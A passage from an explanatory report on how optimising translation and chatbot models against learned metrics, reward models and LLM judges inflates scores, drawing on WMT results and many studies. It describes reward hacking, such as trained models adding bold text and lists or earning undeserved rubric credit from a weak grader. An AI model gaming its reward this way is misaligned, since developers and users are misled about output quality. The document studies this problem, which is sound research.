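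These curves all come from reward models, and most of the experiments used another model's scores as the measure of true quality. Similarity metrics may have curves with the same shapes, but these studies don't show where quality would peak if BERTScore or COMET were optimised.

### When the texts change for other reasons

Even without being optimised, a metric can lose agreement with people when the texts it scores come from a new domain or from newer systems. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tests metrics in a new domain, biomedical translation. Metrics fitted to human ratings, such as COMET, lost much more of their correlation with human judgements than lexical metrics or learned metrics that were not fitted to ratings. Two years earlier, the organisers of WMT's metrics competition had called the fitted metrics robust to different domains.

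Sometimes a metric's correlation with human ratings falls even though the metric is as accurate as before. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares metrics with expert ratings of translations of Galen, an ancient Greek physician. For a text whose translations varied widely in quality, BERTScore correlated with the ratings at 0.85. For another, where nearly all the translations were good, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings.

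The ratings had a standard deviation of 26.2 for the first text and 4.8 for the other, a ratio $k$ of 0.18. If a metric has the same error on both, a correlation of $r$ on the more varied text becomes

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

on the more uniform one. With $r$ at 0.85, $r'$ is only 0.28, which a small study could easily miss. So the narrower range alone could explain the result.

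A narrow range is still a problem for anyone selecting outputs, because the metric has to separate candidates that are all fairly good. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) finds that metrics are poor at distinguishing translations of the same source sentence, especially when none has a serious error. They also tend to underrate good translations and overrate poor ones. As translation systems improve, more of their candidates fall into this range, so the same metric becomes less useful.

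The human ratings can also be at fault. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement between human annotators varies considerably with the language pair, the domain and the annotation scheme. No metric can correlate strongly with ratings that are mostly noise. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that later tests of established metrics have often found weak or inconsistent correlations, and noisy ratings may be one reason. Messick calls validity "an evolving property" and validation a continuing process.

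A developer can separate these causes from optimisation by having people rate ordinary samples and optimised outputs from the same system on the same prompts. Errors the metric makes on the ordinary samples probably come from the domain or the metric's age, while errors it makes only on the optimised outputs probably come from optimisation. Average ratings are a better guide here than correlations, because optimised outputs usually have a narrower range of scores.

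The two problems need different remedies. New ratings can adapt a metric to biomedical texts, and it should then work until the texts change again. But a model in training starts to exploit an updated metric as soon as that metric becomes the reward. Repeated updates can still help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same.

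### How much optimisation still helps?

None of this means that developers should avoid imperfect metrics. Tan and colleagues, whose method produced the Chinese "Icelandic", also used COMETKiwi to choose English-to-Japanese translations. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 sentences for each model on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
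| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. Every model improved, even with over a thousand candidates to choose from. The gains over greedy decoding might be smaller, because the baseline is a single random sample, which can be poor. The annotators also rated only the two extremes, so we can't tell from the study whether quality had peaked in between.

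The metric was the same for Icelandic, but the candidates were much worse, and the lexical metric chrF++ fell for every model except the largest as the number of samples grew. When a system produces few good texts, the one with the highest score is more often one whose score is too high. A number of samples that is safe for one language or model may therefore be too many for another.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the benefit before any optimisation. For a small divergence $K$, they show that the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

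$$\Delta \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

This has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$ sampling. The coefficient $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between score and quality, times the standard deviation of quality. $B$ depends on the quality of texts whose scores are far from the average, so two metrics with the same correlation can produce different gains. In the model with normal errors, $B$ is zero. A negative $B$ means the gain starts to level off.

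Predictions from both coefficients were more accurate than predictions from $A$ alone on ratings of summaries and translations. But Choi and colleagues tested the formula only up to a divergence of 0.10, and choosing the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19. In most of their tests, the score being optimised was one person's rating rather than a learned metric. In a small experiment with actual training, the gain was about half that predicted for an ideal optimiser.

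For stronger selection, a developer can measure how quality changes with the rank of the score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this relationship to decide when to limit the number of samples, and Khalaf and colleagues use it to find the best number. If $q(u)$ is the average quality of texts whose score is higher than a share $u$ of all samples, the expected quality of the best of $n$ is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

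One set of ratings is therefore enough to estimate the result for any $n$, as long as it includes enough high-scoring texts. With 100 samples, half of the selected texts come from the top 0.7% of scores. A thousand randomly chosen texts would contain only about seven from that group, so raters need to see extra high-scoring texts.

They also need to record whether each text has the right form. If they rate only the content, $f(n)$ can keep rising while a growing share of the selected answers are questions, apologies or mixtures that nobody asked for.

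## Can a second metric show whether the gain is real?

Developers usually optimise one metric and check the result with another instead of collecting human ratings. For example, they might select translations with COMET and take a rise in the BLEURT score as evidence of a real improvement. This check works when the two metrics have different errors. But learned metrics have many errors in common, so the second score can rise even when human raters see no improvement.

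Pombal and colleagues call the underlying problem metric interference, which means using the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it. They write the evaluation score as

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}\big(x,\ h(x; \mathcal{M}'),\ r\big)$$

where the metric $\mathcal{M}$ compares the output $h$ for input $x$ with the reference $r$, and the output itself depends on a metric $\mathcal{M}'$. Interference is direct if $\mathcal{M}'$ selects the outputs, as in MBR, and indirect if it shapes the model through training data or rewards. The two metrics don't have to be identical. It is enough that they overrate the same texts.

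### When one metric chooses the translations

Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, and used MBR with different metrics to select one. The table shows English to Chinese, where the effects were largest. MetricX, a learned metric from Google, predicts an error score, so lower is better.

| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
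|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Selecting with COMET raised COMET by 1.2 points. When neither of two systems has been tuned on COMET, a gap that large normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. A check with COMETKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX would have confirmed the gain, but BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell a lot. In the other three translation directions (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), all the neural metrics rose, so a check with BLEURT would also have confirmed the gain.

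The fall in chrF may only reflect different wording, not worse translations. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), MBR with BLEURT chose translations worded very differently from beam search output, and professional translators rated them significantly higher. Lexical metrics can therefore be biased against a system tuned on a learned metric, while similar learned metrics can be biased towards it.

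To separate interference from ordinary improvement, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of raising the COMET score. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they kept the small model and selected outputs with COMET, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences, and for about 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Even sentences with no change in chrF tended to gain on COMET. Selecting with BLEURT inflated COMET scores similarly, but less strongly. The researchers also found the same kind of shift between COMET and human scores.

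Filtering training data caused milder interference. Pombal and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 2B on data chosen at random or by one of three metrics. Filtering improved scores on most metrics, but the best filter depended on the metric used for evaluation. The model trained on XCOMET's selection scored highest on both versions of XCOMET, with and without a reference, and the model trained on MetricX's selection scored highest on both versions of MetricX. The model trained on COMETKiwi's selection scored highest on COMETKiwi and COMET, but also on BLEURT, BLEU and chrF, which is somewhat better evidence that the gain is real.

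### What human raters found

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the safeguard against human judgment. They drew 128 translations per source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them using 12 metrics as MBR utilities and using five reference-free metrics. Selecting with a neural metric generally raised scores on related metrics and lowered scores on lexical ones, as in the English–Chinese results. Human annotators then marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

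The annotators did not rate MBR with a single neural metric above greedy decoding, although related metrics showed an improvement. A developer who followed the usual advice and evaluated with a different neural metric from the one used for selection would have reported a gain that the annotators didn't find.

This seems to conflict with the 2022 result for BLEURT. One possible reason is that a large language model produces more good translations than an older system did, so the metrics have to distinguish between translations of similar quality, which they do poorly. The baselines also differed, since the 2022 study compared MBR with beam search rather than greedy decoding.

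An ensemble, which selects with several metrics at once, did beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues combined ranks, so the metrics did not need a common scale. In an invented example with three metrics, one translation ranks 1st, 50th and 60th among the 128 candidates, an average of 37. Another ranks 5th, 8th and 11th, an average of 8, and the ensemble selects it. A text that exploits a flaw in one metric is therefore unlikely to be selected unless the other metrics have the same flaw. Training on a pair of metrics, which stopped the hotel sentence, relies on the same principle.

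But an ensemble makes evaluation harder. A metric that helps choose the output can't also be used to check it independently, and the remaining metrics are probably related to those in the ensemble. The evidence that ensembles work comes from the human annotators, and a developer who adopts an ensemble will need human ratings too.

### Why the two scores cannot settle it

The best-of-100 calculation from the previous section shows what a second metric can reveal. Suppose that two metrics $M_1$ and $M_2$ both measure quality $Q$, share an error $S$, and each have a separate error of their own:

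$$M_1 = Q + S + E_1, \qquad M_2 = Q + S + E_2$$

As before, all the parts are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero. A system selects the sample with the highest $M_1$ out of 100, and the developer checks it with $M_2$. The expected value of each part in the selected text is 2.51 times its variance, divided by the standard deviation of $M_1$. The table gives three cases in which $M_1$ has a variance of 2:

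| Variance of quality | Variance of shared error | Variance of each separate error | Gain on $M_1$ | Gain on $M_2$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 0.89 |

The developer sees the same two scores in every row, though quality improves three times as much in the top row as in the bottom one. The drop from 3.55 to 2.66 shows only the separate error in $M_1$, not the shared error. The correlation between the metrics doesn't help either, because it is 0.75 in all three rows. Pombal and colleagues measured the same correlation between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. The rows differ in how well $M_1$ agrees with people, with a correlation with quality of 0.87 in the top row and 0.50 in the bottom one.

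Shared errors probably arise because many learned metrics use similar networks, learn from the same collections of human ratings and compete in the same test. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) finds that WMT's standard procedure for ranking metrics favours those that respond to adequacy (whether a translation preserves the meaning of the source) over those that respond to fluency. Under that procedure, a large version of COMETKiwi significantly outperformed a version of MetricX, but the order reversed when the researchers added artificial translation systems to balance the two qualities. Developers who keep whichever metric does best at WMT will therefore tend to end up with metrics that all underrate fluency.

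### Tuned systems in the WMT rankings

The WMT competition has twice shown that metrics and human ratings can differ for tuned systems. In 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The organisers had followed the usual safeguard by ranking systems with MetricX and COMETKiwi instead of COMET.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) averages five scores from three kinds of evaluator. XCOMET and MetricX compare a translation with a reference, COMETKiwi works without one, and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, grade translations directly. Kocmi and colleagues warned that the result might still favour systems that rerank their outputs with metrics, and noted that learned metrics often correlate strongly with one another. The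 language-model grades were partly meant to reduce this bias, but some entrants had used the same grading method as a reward in training.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first on the automatic scores in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results as ranges of ranks, to allow for statistical uncertainty. The system's range included first place in only two pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on scores from XCOMET-XXL and grades from the language model DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used neither of these evaluators, but it did use a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL and the same prompting method with a different language model.

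The organisers say only that this training may explain the discrepancy. They saw similar drops for other systems, some of which had also used metrics in training or reranking. The automatic ranking overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT but was correct that it was a good system. Among the systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness, it was still the best in ten of the 16 language pairs, and in five others its range of ranks began at second place overall.

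The exception among the 16 pairs was English to Bhojpuri, a language spoken in India and Nepal. The organisers didn't trust learned metrics for Bhojpuri or Maasai, so they used only chrF++, a lexical metric. It detected a serious failure in Bhojpuri, ranking Shy-hunyuan-MT far down the list. Human raters gave the system 1.7 out of 100, the lowest score of the 19 translations they judged. But for Maasai, chrF++ ranked the same system first, while human raters gave it 4.8 out of 100, about half the best score.

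Interference can also affect which systems people evaluate. In 2025, WMT had money for human evaluation of about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers used the automatic ranking to choose them, giving priority to eight systems within the size and openness limits. Systems that weren't chosen kept their automatic rank as the official result, so an untuned system could lose its place to a tuned one without any human evaluation to correct the error. For 2026, WMT (2026) dropped this step and planned human evaluation for every entry.

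Entrants have been looking for selection methods that agree better with human judgments. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares its candidate translations with one another in a round-robin vote. The resulting rankings correlated much better with human judgments than those of standard metric-guided selection. This is promising, but a higher correlation over all candidates doesn't guarantee that the winning candidate is better.

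### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the inflated metric instead of replacing it. Their method, MintAdjust, predicts the COMET score a translation would have received if nobody had optimised for COMET. They train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as the same model with greedy decoding. The forest learns to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. For the system optimised for COMET, this prediction replaces the actual COMET score. The method needs no human ratings.

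The researchers tested it on the Tower-v2 entry from WMT24, by comparing that system with each of the others. Their measure was soft pairwise accuracy,

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \big|p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

where $p^{h}_{ij}$ is the p-value for the hypothesis that people prefer system $i$ to system $j$, and $p^{m}_{ij}$ is the same for the metric. A metric does well if it ranks the systems as people do and with similar confidence. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, the pair counts as 0.72.

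| Score | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, used for selection | 0.8277 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust beat uncorrected COMET by tiny margins, 0.0001 over all comparisons and 0.007 in comparisons involving the strongest systems. On individual translations it also led by only 0.0001, and a simple average of the metrics did slightly better than either.

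Some variants did better. Accuracy over all comparisons rose to 0.866 when the forest learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics. But averaging the same metrics without learning gave 0.846, so much of the gain came from the choice of metrics. The researchers found the 0.866 variant by comparing results on the test data, and all the results concern a single tuned system.

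Switching metrics helped little. The system used COMET to choose its translations, yet XCOMET, MetricX and COMETKiwi ranked it no more accurately than COMET did. chrF, the metric least related to COMET, did much worse than all of them. None of these metrics was both independent of COMET and accurate, as a second metric needs to be.

### The same pattern in radiology reports

The problem isn't specific to translation. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, studied 13 models that describe chest X-rays. They drew 32 reports per image and selected one by MBR with three different utilities. CheXbert compares which of 14 findings two reports mention, RadGraph compares their clinical terms and the relations between them, and ROUGE-L compares word sequences. The table gives the average change on MIMIC-CXR, a large set of hospital X-rays, when RadGraph or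 ROUGE-L replaced CheXbert as the utility:

| Score against the real report | Selecting with RadGraph | Selecting with ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 14 findings | −0.028 | −0.036 |
| RadGraph | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.023 | +0.037 |
| GREEN | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| RaTEScore | +0.014 | +0.009 |
| BLEU | +0.008 | +0.015 |

GREEN and RaTEScore are also metrics for medical reports. A team choosing between ROUGE-L and CheXbert as an optimisation target would prefer ROUGE-L if it compared the results on four held-out metrics (RadGraph, GREEN, RaTEScore and BLEU), but CheXbert if it checked the findings. The table doesn't show which reports are better for patients, because optimising for CheXbert gives an advantage on findings, just as optimising for RadGraph gives one on RadGraph, and no clinician judged the reports.

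A comparison with greedy decoding shows more clearly what several agreeing metrics can miss. It uses one of the models on IU-Xray, a smaller dataset with 446 test images:

| Selection | GREEN | RadGraph | F1, all 14 findings | F1, five selected findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.573 | 0.312 | 0.552 | 0.073 |
| Highest average word overlap | 0.599 | 0.396 | 0.583 | 0 |
| Highest average embedding similarity | 0.602 | 0.374 | 0.584 | 0 |

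With either similarity rule, three of the four scores improved while F1 on the five findings fell to zero, meaning the selected reports didn't correctly identify a single case. The most likely reason is that a typical sampled report describes a normal chest, so a report that mentions an abnormality is less similar to the rest. Greedy decoding had already missed most of these cases, so the absolute loss is small. On MIMIC-CXR, the same two rules improved all four scores, including F1 on the five findings.

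The researchers saw the loss only because they had counted those findings separately. The other scores, including the F1 over all 14 findings, went up. A chatbot's rare clarifying questions could disappear unnoticed in the same way.

### Would these checks detect a wrong form?

A second metric can't detect some changes of layout. COMET and the original BLEURT both discard line breaks, so checking COMET with BLEURT won't show whether the line breaks are right. A lexical metric may not help either. WMT25, for example, ran chrF++ with a setting that ignores spacing. If a system runs the lines of a poem or an address together, all three scores stay the same.

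The closest real test of form comes from the 2025 translations into Egyptian Arabic. Many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian variety that the task required. Dialect isn't a dialogue act, an emotion or a layout, but like them it is a property of the whole text that can be wrong when the content is right. These are the human and automatic scores of four systems, with GPT-4.1 and Command A appearing both as translators and as judges:

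| System | Human raters | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 80.0 | 75.8 |
| Algharb | 3.2 | 0.645 | 0.328 | −6.5 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 |

WMT reversed the sign of MetricX, so higher is better in every column. All three learned metrics ranked the two systems that people rejected above the two that people liked. XCOMET and MetricX did this even with access to a human reference translation, which raters scored at 78.5. GPT-4.1 as a judge put the four systems in roughly the right order, but it gave about 75 out of 100 to translations that people scored at 3. The three annotators' ratings correlated at 0.96, so the human scores were not just noise.

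Kocmi and colleagues don't say which systems used the wrong variety, so linking that error to these four sets of scores is an inference. Optimisation is also not the only cause, because human raters gave some general-purpose systems scores close to zero too. But the case shows that five evaluators of three kinds can all give high scores to translations that people consider nearly worthless. A sixth evaluator with the same weakness would have made the ranking look more reliable without improving it.

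More blatant errors do affect the scores. When the organisers replaced a translation with a copy of its source text, the COMETKiwi score fell from 0.55 to 0.23, and a text that was half source and half translation scored 0.38. But across the real submissions, the metrics' scores correlated only weakly with whether the text was in the right language.

Disagreement between metrics might still be a useful warning. For 24% of translated paragraphs, the metrics' ranks for the same system differed by at least 60% of the ranking's length, although their averages over whole test sets correlated well. A developer could send such paragraphs to human raters. However, the organisers found no consistent link between these disagreements and copied text or wrong languages. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that every metric misses.

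Ensembles and corrections have the same limit. MintAdjust can use only the information in its input scores, so if none of them changes with the form of the text, its prediction won't either. An ensemble can do better if one of its metrics detects form, but not when all the others score the wrong text higher. In the router example, the mixed answer would still win if it received more than half credit on most of the metrics for resembling each format.

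Measuring the form directly is often easier. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet, and one WMT25 task required Cyrillic. A simple count showed that one entry, UvA-MT, had written 96% of its words in Latin letters. Human raters gave it 76 out of 100, but the automatic ranking placed it slightly ahead of two systems they had scored at about 90. Measuring dialogue act or emotion requires a trained classifier instead of a count. If that classifier also selects the outputs, it becomes an interfering metric, so the evaluation needs a different classifier or human raters.

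Human raters also need to know which form the task requires. Some of the Serbian annotators marked every word in the wrong alphabet as an error, but they scored such passages anywhere from 10 to 90. A researcher who reviewed the annotations thought that UvA-MT's translations might be better than their official score suggested. The 2026 competition gave systems instructions on matters such as formality, emotional style and structured formats. Kocmi (2026), one of the organisers, explained on the competition's mailing list that annotators would see the same instructions, so they could mark a system down for not following them.

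## Are preference models and LLM judges better targets?

Preference models and LLM judges have one clear advantage over similarity metrics because they take the user's request as input and can detect when an answer has the wrong form. But they also score some forms too highly, such as lists and bold text, and a system that optimises for their scores produces those forms more often.

A preference model, usually called a reward model, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the scores:

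$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts a preference model's scores to make the recorded choices probable. If people usually reject answers that ignore a requested format, the model can learn to give such answers lower scores. An LLM judge can work without this training. A developer gives it the request, the answer, grading instructions and sometimes a reference, and it returns a score.

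In the router case, either model could read "Pick one format only" and mark the mixed answer down. BLEURT never sees that sentence.

### An LLM judge as the MBR utility

Wu and colleagues, who tested MBR with BERTScore and ROUGE, also tried an LLM judge as the utility. Their main judge, Prometheus 2, has 7 billion parameters. It reads the prompt, a candidate and another sample that serves as the reference, then writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 5. The table sets its average gains over greedy decoding beside the BERTScore result given earlier:

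| Selection rule | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with BERTScore | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Prometheus, scoring each candidate alone | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Starling reward model, scoring each candidate alone | not reported | 0.34 |

In a study by Wu and colleagues, comparing candidates with one another worked better than scoring each one alone for all six judges. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the MT-Bench gain was 0.41 with comparisons and 0.06 without. The researchers suggest that the judges grade poorly without a reference, and that averaging smooths out their mistakes. The reward model did well without references, perhaps because its continuous scores can separate candidates that Prometheus gives the same whole-number score.

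GPT-4o graded both benchmarks, so some of the gain could be metric interference between two LLM judges. Four volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers from Llama 2 70B. They preferred the MBR answer in 18 pairs and the greedy answer in 10, and had no preference in 32. An imbalance that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

The method also requires about 900 judgments per prompt for 30 candidates, which Eikema and colleagues call computationally prohibitive during decoding. Wu and colleagues avoid making these judgments during decoding by training the model on the judge's choices. They sampled 12 answers for each of 3,000 prompts and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. After three such rounds, a 13-billion-parameter model using greedy decoding won 15.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The original model had won 8.2% with greedy decoding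 and 13.6% with MBR. The volunteers preferred the trained model by 28 pairs to 6. The same training with ROUGE instead of the judge brought little improvement.

The judge hardly changed the layout of the answers. About 70% of the greedy answers from two Llama 3 models contained a list, compared with 72% of the MBR answers. The low sampling temperature probably left the judge few different layouts to choose from.

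MBR with a judge can still select a mixed answer, because it averages over references of different forms. Wu and colleagues instructed their Llama 3 judges that a good answer should "share the content and style of the reference answer". Suppose such a judge gives an email 5 against another email, 2 against a list and 4 against the mixed answer, and gives the mixed answer 4 in every comparison. In the six-candidate router example, an email then averages 3.6 and the mixed answer wins with 4.0. An email wins only if the judge also penalises the mixed answer for breaking the user's instruction. Eikema and colleagues didn't include an LLM judge in their tests of cluster optimality.

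### Lists, bold text and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much formatting alone affects these models. They took answers with a particular feature, removed only that feature, and had each model compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature. A model that ignored the feature would choose each version half of the time. The table shows how often three models preferred the version with the feature:

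| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | FsfairX reward model | OffsetBias reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| List | 75.8% | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Link | 87.3% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 59.5% | 30.5% |

Some departure from 50% in favour of the original may be right, because a list can be harder to read without its markers. But the models disagree too much about emoji for all of them to be right.

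People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. The preferred answers also had more bold text and lists. But the answers differed in content too, so the votes don't show how much the formatting mattered.

A reward model can learn to prefer bold text or lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues first removed every answer with the relevant formatting from a training set. They then added pairs that differed only in bold text, with the bold version labelled as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

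Models trained on these rewards then used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when training kept drawing new samples from the updated model, because each round could build on the last. *BLEUBERI* shows how large the difference between rewards can be. It measures the share of answers with Markdown, the marks that chat interfaces display as headers, bold text and so on:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
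|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the references | 48% | 42% |
| GRPO with BLEU | 71% | 62% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 91% | 91% |

Some of these habits don't come from the reward. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with BLEU began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references began that way. *BLEUBERI* suggests that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency the model already had.

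### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Deleting the biased examples has serious drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became less accurate. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about filtering.

A better method gives the reward model two outputs that add up to the total score. Training pushes one output to track the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, so a developer can discard the first. The method lowered the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test.

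Correcting one bias can leave another in place or make it worse. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists. Length bias is also hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports four correlations between length and reward, ranging from 0.27 to 0.47. After a correction to the rewards, none had fallen significantly and one had risen from 0.37 to 0.44.

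Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show a similar effect in training in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty.

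The researchers conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation towards confidence. A simpler explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it directly. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have considered the correction a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful reward correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell the two apart. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring several features of the new outputs. Layout features are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

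*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one. The longer answer is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much Markdown, so a reward model that simply favours longer, more heavily formatted answers would get every pair wrong.

### Why word overlap can work as a reward

Given the trouble with reward models, the success of BLEU in *BLEUBERI* is less surprising. These are the average results on four instruction-following benchmarks for Qwen2.5 7B:

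| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 |
| Ordinary training on the references, one pass | 40.0 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 |
| Ordinary training, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 |

The LLM judge GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. If it is biased towards Markdown, as GPT-4 Turbo was towards bold text and lists, that would have helped the model trained with the reward model more than the one trained with BLEU.

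For the same number of training steps, ordinary training on the references did about as well as either reward. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the references, and that BLEU is one of several ways to learn from them. BERTScore did no better than BLEU; with five references per prompt, both produced an average of 44.2.

Good references already have a suitable form. In one example, a user asks for a verdict on some financial advice as a JSON object, a structured data format, with two named fields. An answer in that format gets a BLEU score of 8.7, and a plain answer with the same verdict gets 2.7. BLEU is computed without the user's request, but the formatted answer scores higher because it shares the field names with the reference.

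BLEU's agreement with human preferences depends heavily on the quality of the references. On 889 Chatbot Arena prompts, BLEU agreed with people's choices more than 72% of the time when the references came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. With references from a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, agreement fell to 61%, below the 65% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. Two reward models agreed with people about 77% of the time.

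Even a strong model can supply unsuitable references. Training on references from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 34.6, almost the same as no training, while references from Claude gave 42.4. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but training limited the trained model's answers to 512, so they often couldn't match the references' length.

The method should work best when the reference's form is the only suitable one and includes recognisable text, such as field names or headers. If either advice or a clarifying question would be a reasonable reply, and the reference gives advice, BLEU will score a good question poorly.

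### Rubrics: a list of requirements

A rubric can state the required form directly, for example "asks which router model the customer has before suggesting a fix". For each prompt, the rubric lists criteria with weights $w_j$, and an LLM decides whether the answer meets each one ($s_j = 1$) or not ($s_j = 0$). The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

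This reward is only as reliable as the model that checks the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had three leading models check whether Qwen deserved the credit it had just begun to receive on particular criteria. With the weak grader, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% later. With the strong grader, they rejected 15% to 21%, and the share didn't rise.

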